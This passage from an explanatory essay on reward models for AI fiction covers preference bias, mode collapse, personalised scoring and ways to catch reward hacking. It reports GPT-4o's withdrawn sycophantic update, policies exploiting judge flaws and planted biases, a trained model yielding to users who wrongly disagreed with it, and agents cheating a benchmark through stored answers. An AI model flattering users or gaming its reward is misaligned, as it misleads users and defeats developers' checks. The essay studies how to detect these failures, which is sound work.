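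Similar prompts explain some of the likeness between models. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) compared 51,240 of these AI stories on 213 of the features. Two models' stories for the same prompt were 41% closer than their stories for different prompts on similar subjects. Ignoring the features most closely related to each prompt hardly changed this. But each prompt was reconstructed from a finished human story and may fix much of the plot, so several people writing from it might also produce similar stories. We can't test this with the original story, because the prompt came from it.

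### A small preference for the familiar

None of these comparisons shows that averaging over different tastes caused the sameness. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another cause, which would operate even if all readers had the same taste. People tend to favour familiar text, as cognitive psychology has found, and the reward model learns this tendency from their preference labels.

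*Verbalized Sampling* reports a bias toward familiar text in existing preference datasets. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters favoured text to which an untuned model assigned higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. This suggests that familiar answers don't win only because they are right more often. Collecting more labels would not remove the bias, since a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would share it.

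The KL-penalised optimum shows how strongly training could magnify it. Suppose a text earns a bonus of α times the logarithm of its starting probability, and all texts are otherwise equally good. The optimal policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β).

Suppose a starting model writes three equally good metaphors for time with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 3, and training changes the probabilities to 89%, 11% and 0.4%. With that bonus, raters would prefer the most common metaphor to the next only 52% of the time, so a bias too small to notice in any one comparison can nearly eliminate the rarest option.

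This account fits the very short stories discussed earlier, which members of the public rated lower when they differed in meaning from the others. It fits Reddit's voters less well, because they rewarded unexpected twists. Taste also cannot be the only cause of repetition, because models repeat themselves even when no answer is more appealing than another. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt asked for an even spread over several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one. It attributes this to training models to follow instructions.

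In that paper, Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no retraining. They ask the model for several metaphors, with a probability for each, instead of just one. A model that always gives the river when asked for one metaphor may still list the thief and the weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the simpler change of rewording the request, using 15 models and 12 topics. One version told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Variety more than tripled by one measure, which estimates how many directions the answers' vectors vary in. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the metaphors.

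### Scores with a spread, and rewards for rare drafts

Developers can also change the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each text instead of one number. A wide range indicates that raters apply different standards. They tested this on chatbot replies, with half the data labeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The data didn't mark which was which, but the method still detected the disagreement. In one version, the text itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, and 53% for one trained on both halves.

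They then used the bottom of the range as the score. An ordinary reward model rated the harmful reply higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. With the cautious score, the figure was 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. Caution makes sense when low scores indicate harm, but in fiction the same rule would penalise any story that some readers love and others dislike, and so favour inoffensive ones. A developer of a writing tool would do better to treat a wide range as a reason to keep both kinds of draft.

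The range can also be hard to estimate, because a 60% vote for A over B looks the same whether readers have weak preferences or strong, opposing ones. Only comparisons with other texts can help distinguish these cases, and the proof about anonymous comparisons still applies.

Other methods reward variety directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes DivPO, which selects training responses that are both good and rare. Another method changes the training objective to give unusual answers more weight, and a third, CRPO, rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Suppose four drafts score 8, 8, 7 and 3, where both 8s use the river and the 7 uses a thief. A rule that picks the rarest draft scoring at least 7 would choose the draft with the thief.

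All of this depends on the quality score that decides which drafts are good enough. Literary nonsense is rare, and GPT models scored it highly in Heilig's tests, so a bonus for rarity could make a policy more likely to write it. Variety also doesn't ensure that readers get the text they prefer. In the example with 100 readers, the policy that wrote both versions gave only 52% of them the one they preferred.

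### A score for each reader

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, tested whether a reward model can learn one person's taste. Sixty people each read 100 pairs of passages and chose the one they preferred in each pair. The passages were about 150 words long and came from old novels, modern fiction, Reddit stories, poems and machine-written text. Participants also answered a survey about their reading. The researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT, the small network WQRM also uses, separately on each person's choices.

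When trained on 90 of a reader's choices, the personal models predicted the remaining choices 75.8% of the time. With 15 choices, they were right around 70% of the time. A model trained on majority choices predicted the majority 67.7% of the time, about as well as a language model not trained on any of the data. Readers' survey answers about their tastes were of limited use, so asking readers whether they like rich language is a poor substitute for showing them examples and recording what they choose.

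The personal models may have learned fairly crude preferences. Passages in a pair could come from different centuries, and 30% of the pairs set human text against machine text. A reader who always avoids old-fashioned prose is easy to predict, but knowing that preference doesn't help choose between two drafts of the same modern story. The personal models' lead over the majority model also comes from comparing results on different tasks, and with about three readers per pair, the majority vote was itself noisy. Nobody in the study trained a writing model on the personal scores.

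Fitting a score to each reader can take a manageable amount of time and money. Fifteen comparisons require reading 4,500 words, which takes nearly 20 minutes at an ordinary speed, and 90 take almost two hours. Many users would complete 15, but few would complete 90. Retraining a large writing model for each person would be far too expensive, but a small personal model could choose among several drafts from a shared writing model.

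Privacy is a harder problem. A reward model trained on anonymous votes doesn't need to keep a record of who liked what, but a personal model is itself a record of one reader's preferences. A reader's choices between passages about faith, sex or illness could reveal things they have told nobody. Keeping the personal model on the reader's device would reduce the risk, though the company running the writing model would still see which drafts it sent.

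The objection about flattery applies even if the data stay private. A personal score reflects what a reader likes now, and a model that follows it closely will seldom show that reader anything else. Someone who could come to enjoy ornate prose after a few good examples might never see them. If familiarity sways readers as much as *Verbalized Sampling* suggests, a personal score would also include that bias, and each reader's stories would become repetitive in their own way. Personal scores do remove the incentive to lie about one's taste, since a false vote would only make the reader's own stories worse.

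A writing tool could avoid some of these problems by showing two quite different drafts and letting the reader choose. In the example, showing a plain and an ornate version side by side would give readers all 220 units of benefit without a stored profile, and each reader would see a little of the other version. Readers would have to look at twice as much text, which is a small burden for a paragraph but a large one for a novel.

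## Checks that detect drift between scores and readers

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the same week.

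OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial alone. The company did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 2 points on user feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.2.

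### The testers who thought something was off

Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about tone and style but did not name flattery as the problem, and none of OpenAI's launch evaluations measured flattery. The company released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

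Hands-on testing was thus the only check that revealed a problem. The launch went ahead anyway because the testers had only an impression, the other two sets of results were favourable, and no rule allowed an impression to stop a launch. The A/B test was also less independent than it looked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the things such tests measure, and the update had just made those clicks part of the reward, so the updated model should do well on the test.

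The New York Times later reported that users of the winning version were also more likely to come back every day (quoted by the blogger varunprajan in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*). According to The Decoder, return rates had become a key measure of success at ChatGPT. A user may return because a reply was useful or because it was pleasant, and the rate doesn't distinguish the two.

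Some users want a warmer model. When OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's full retirement for 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among users who found its successor cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o daily. They were not defending the withdrawn update, but their attachment to GPT-4o shows that the testers' unease could not represent every user's view.

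### Before training, estimate which flaw the policy will find

A judge can have a serious flaw that never matters because the policy never writes anything that triggers it. Lyu, Zhou and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply two rates that a developer can measure before training:

exposure = outputs per training step × share of outputs with the flaw × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts.

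Suppose a story judge wrongly rewards 80% of drafts that contain self-praise, but the starting policy praises its own work in only one draft in 500. The judge also wrongly rewards 40% of drafts with stock similes, which appear in one draft in five. With 256 drafts per step, the judge gives about 0.4 undeserved rewards per step for self-praise and about 20 for stock similes. An audit of the judge alone would rank self-praise as the bigger danger, but the policy will probably learn to use stock similes first.

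The experiments used mathematics, where a hidden answer key showed which accepted answers were wrong. Lyu and colleagues listed 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept, and measured how often each judge accepted each kind on 471 problems. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy using GRPO, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The flaw the judge accepted most often came first in only 6, and the one the policy wrote most often came first in 2.

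A judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was right about 97.9% of these answers and another about 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. GRPO rewards an output for scoring above its group's average, and on a hard problem a worthless answer that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only one in its group to score at all. Each such success counted about 2.6 times as much as a success on an easy problem. If the same holds for fiction, exploits should spread fastest on prompts where the policy scores badly without them.

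The forecast covers only the first flaw. In three of four follow-up runs designed to set two flaws against each other, the second took over by step 300. Lyu and colleagues blocked the first flaw in two runs, and the policy began exploiting another only 10 and 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting the original.

The researchers also had to make the flaws more common, because only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers contained any of them. In the main runs, the examples they added made up as much as about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. In six further runs, where the examples made up less than 4%, exposure again identified the first flaw every time. The method still needs a list of suspected flaws, and prose has no answer key to show which rewards are undeserved. A developer could insert a known fault into otherwise unchanged drafts and see how often the judge's score fails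 to fall, but somebody has to decide what counts as a fault.

### During training, bring in a second judge and count habits

A flaw missing from the list may show up as a growing gap between the training judge's scores and those of a judge from another model family. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues scored the same outputs with the training judge and a stronger judge from another family every 20 steps, using prompts from outside the training set. They also tracked the share of criteria that the training judge marked as met but the stronger judge rejected, and a developer can use these disagreements to decide where to look.

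The size of the gap means little on its own, because one judge may be more generous. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, recommends subtracting the starting gap and reporting both scores. Suppose two judges who mark out of ten give the starting policy 7.0 and 5.5, and later give it 8.5 and 6.0. The gap has grown by 1.0, but the second judge's score has still risen. If the scores then move to 9.0 and 5.4, the gap has grown by 2.1 since the start, and the second judge's score is below its starting value. This pattern is the overoptimisation curve from the earlier experiments. A developer who recorded only the gap could not tell the two situations apart.

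A second judge can also be fooled, so a small gap between its scores and the first judge's is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes Liu and colleagues' use of reasoning judges as having moved the hacking to the reference judge.

A panel of frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that uses only the policy. The policy writes answers after seeing the rubric, and they compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns the rubric, the two probabilities move closer together. In four training runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it couldn't have been used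 to decide when to stop. But the panel used the same rubric, so this check can't reveal that the rubric leaves something out.

Simple counts can reveal changes that judges overlook. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training against a reward model more than doubled the length of a model's answers. In a separate run, such training roughly doubled how often the model gave in when a user disagreed with a correct answer. In both runs, GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

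A judge sees only one story at a time, so variety has to be measured separately. A program can track how often five-word phrases recur across a batch, how similar the stories for one prompt are, and how many share an opening. For pictures, it can track how many are photographic or anime when the prompt asks for neither, since training has moved generators toward both styles. Human work for the same prompts provides a baseline. Tracking many counts will produce some false alarms, though. With 20 unrelated counts and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 64%.

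### Planting a bias to see when the policy finds it

Nobody knows when hacking began in an ordinary run, so nobody can say whether such a warning came early or late. To solve this problem, Wang, Hao and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL, described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One judge scores each output against a rubric. Another adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a single planted feature, such as self-praise. The policy is trained on the total, but the researchers can see both parts.

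They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring outputs with the planted feature had passed their thresholds. The date depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations and used the most common result.

The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the two tasks were following instructions and answering medical questions. Pairing four biases with the two tasks gave eight runs, and the policy exploited the bias in six. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps. It is the odds that an answer that did the task well has the feature, divided by the odds for the other answers, so a ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. The last column gives estimates from an agent that read the training logs.

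| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings and reassuring phrases | Medical | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

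The policy was slower to exploit features that tended to appear in bad answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it appears in, so the policy uses it more and receives the bonus sooner. Six runs with one small model are limited evidence, but the pattern would be a problem for fiction. Vivid images and longer scenes often accompany better writing, so a policy may learn early in training to exploit a judge that overrates them.

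In most runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps after that. A developer who checks only every few hundred steps could miss the whole change, and a public benchmark may not reveal it afterwards. A policy trained on instructions with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a separate test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, by 10.5 to 8.5.

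The agent sees the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early outputs with late ones, guesses what the policy has learned to exploit, counts how often that feature appears, and narrows down the steps at which it took hold. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. The largest error, 82 steps, was for the format bias, which spread so gradually that the researchers' own thresholds placed its onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443. Each log cost about $0.05 to read. A simpler monitor, which judged each of 16 steps separately from three outputs, cost less than a cent but missed three of the six cases.

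All six logs came from runs with hacking, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Trying it on the two runs without hacking would be a first step. The agent also read each log after the run had finished, when the late outputs made the trick obvious. During a live run, it would have to recognise the trick from its first appearances.

### After training, ask enough readers

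None of these checks involves a reader. A blind comparison between outputs of the old version and the new one does, but the difficulty is getting enough answers. If readers are evenly split, the new version wins 50% of the time. To detect that its true win rate is p instead, with 80% power (a four-in-five chance of noticing) and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of comparisons needed is about

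n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (0.5 − p)².

| True win rate of the new version | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 47 |
| 40% | 190 |
| 45% | 780 |
| 48% | 4,900 |

Meta's test of its rubric-trained writers used 38 comparisons. With that many, an even split has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. That is enough to confirm a big improvement, but not to rule out that a model has become noticeably worse.

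The number of answers needed also depends on how the comparison is designed. If a developer compares the old and new versions with a third writer instead of with each other, detecting a fall in the win rate from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560 comparisons for each version. The total is four times the 780 needed for a direct comparison. Asking ten people about each pair of texts also raises the number, because their answers are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, a direct comparison needs nearly 1,500 answers, or 1.9 times as many. It is better to use more prompts and fewer readers per prompt.

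At the rates paid in the imitation study, 780 comparisons would cost $5,850 with trained writers, or $975 with general readers who spend five minutes on each. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of training a large model, but too large to spend at every checkpoint.

The GPT-4o update might have passed even a test of 780 comparisons, because the users who tried it liked it. Flattery is pleasant in a single reply but becomes a problem over weeks, much as a stock phrase becomes tiresome after many stories. To detect this drift, a developer has to give the same readers many outputs from one version, let them use it for a while, and then ask which version they would keep.

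### A judge that agrees with people only on the tuning set

Since readers are expensive, developers often collect a small set of human judgements and adjust an LLM judge until it matches them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a September report on systems in commercial use, shows how this can mislead. Wahi's judge rated the quality of computer code from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories of code, it gave the exact reference score 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 directories it did so only 51.9% of the time.

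Those percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54. If the same 12 matches count in both, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The original 80% was imprecise, since 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%, even before allowing for the tuning. Senior engineers scored the first 15 directories, but a language model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39, so some of the drop may reflect a difference between the engineers and that model.

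In an earlier attempt, a program that rewrote the judge's instructions replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning usable scores. The software then filled in a 3 for every score without warning. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as the best rubric. The same could happen with stories if people give most drafts a 6 or a 7. A judge that gives every draft 6.5 will then have a tiny error, even though it can't tell good drafts from bad ones. A developer should therefore also check whether the judge ranks drafts in the same order as readers do.

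The usual precaution is to tune the judge on some human labels and test it on others. The test set should include labels for the policy's recent outputs, because a judge that matches human labels on old drafts may not match them on new ones.

Wahi also includes test cases that no system could pass legitimately, so a perfect result indicates cheating. In one of his suites, agents scored 100% by finding stored answers, and 68.1% once he removed their access. A developer of a story judge could run a similar check by adding a few stories with shuffled sentences to every batch. If those stories start to score well, the judge's scores no longer depend on whether a story makes sense.

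### What each check costs and misses

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure audit | The known flaw a policy will exploit first | Flaws nobody listed, and later ones | About 12 hours on one modest graphics card in Lyu and colleagues' study |
| Second judge | Points that only the training judge would give | Tricks that work on both judges | Extra model calls at every checkpoint |
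| Counts of length and repetition | Habits spread across many outputs | Whether readers mind them | Almost nothing |
| Agent reading the logs | Tricks that spread during a run | Unknown, as is its rate of false alarms | About $0.05 per run |
| Expert testers | Odd behaviour that nobody thought to measure | Small changes, and tastes the testers don't share | Staff time |
| Blind comparison | A change in what readers prefer | Small changes in small samples, and effects of long use | $975 to $5,850 for 780 comparisons |

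The quick checks are useful for deciding when to run the slower ones. A jump in length or a growing gap between judges doesn't prove that the writing is worse, but it is a reason to pause the run and have people read the outputs.

Developers also need to decide beforehand which check takes precedence when two checks give conflicting results. In Wahi's system, a fixed program's rejection always overrides a language model's approval. That works for a limit on length or repeated phrases, but no program can reject a story because its tone is false. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good, but it has not said how much unease would block a launch. One workable rule would be to hold a release if three of ten testers, working separately, object to the same thing. The release would then wait until readers had used both versions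 for a week and compared them.
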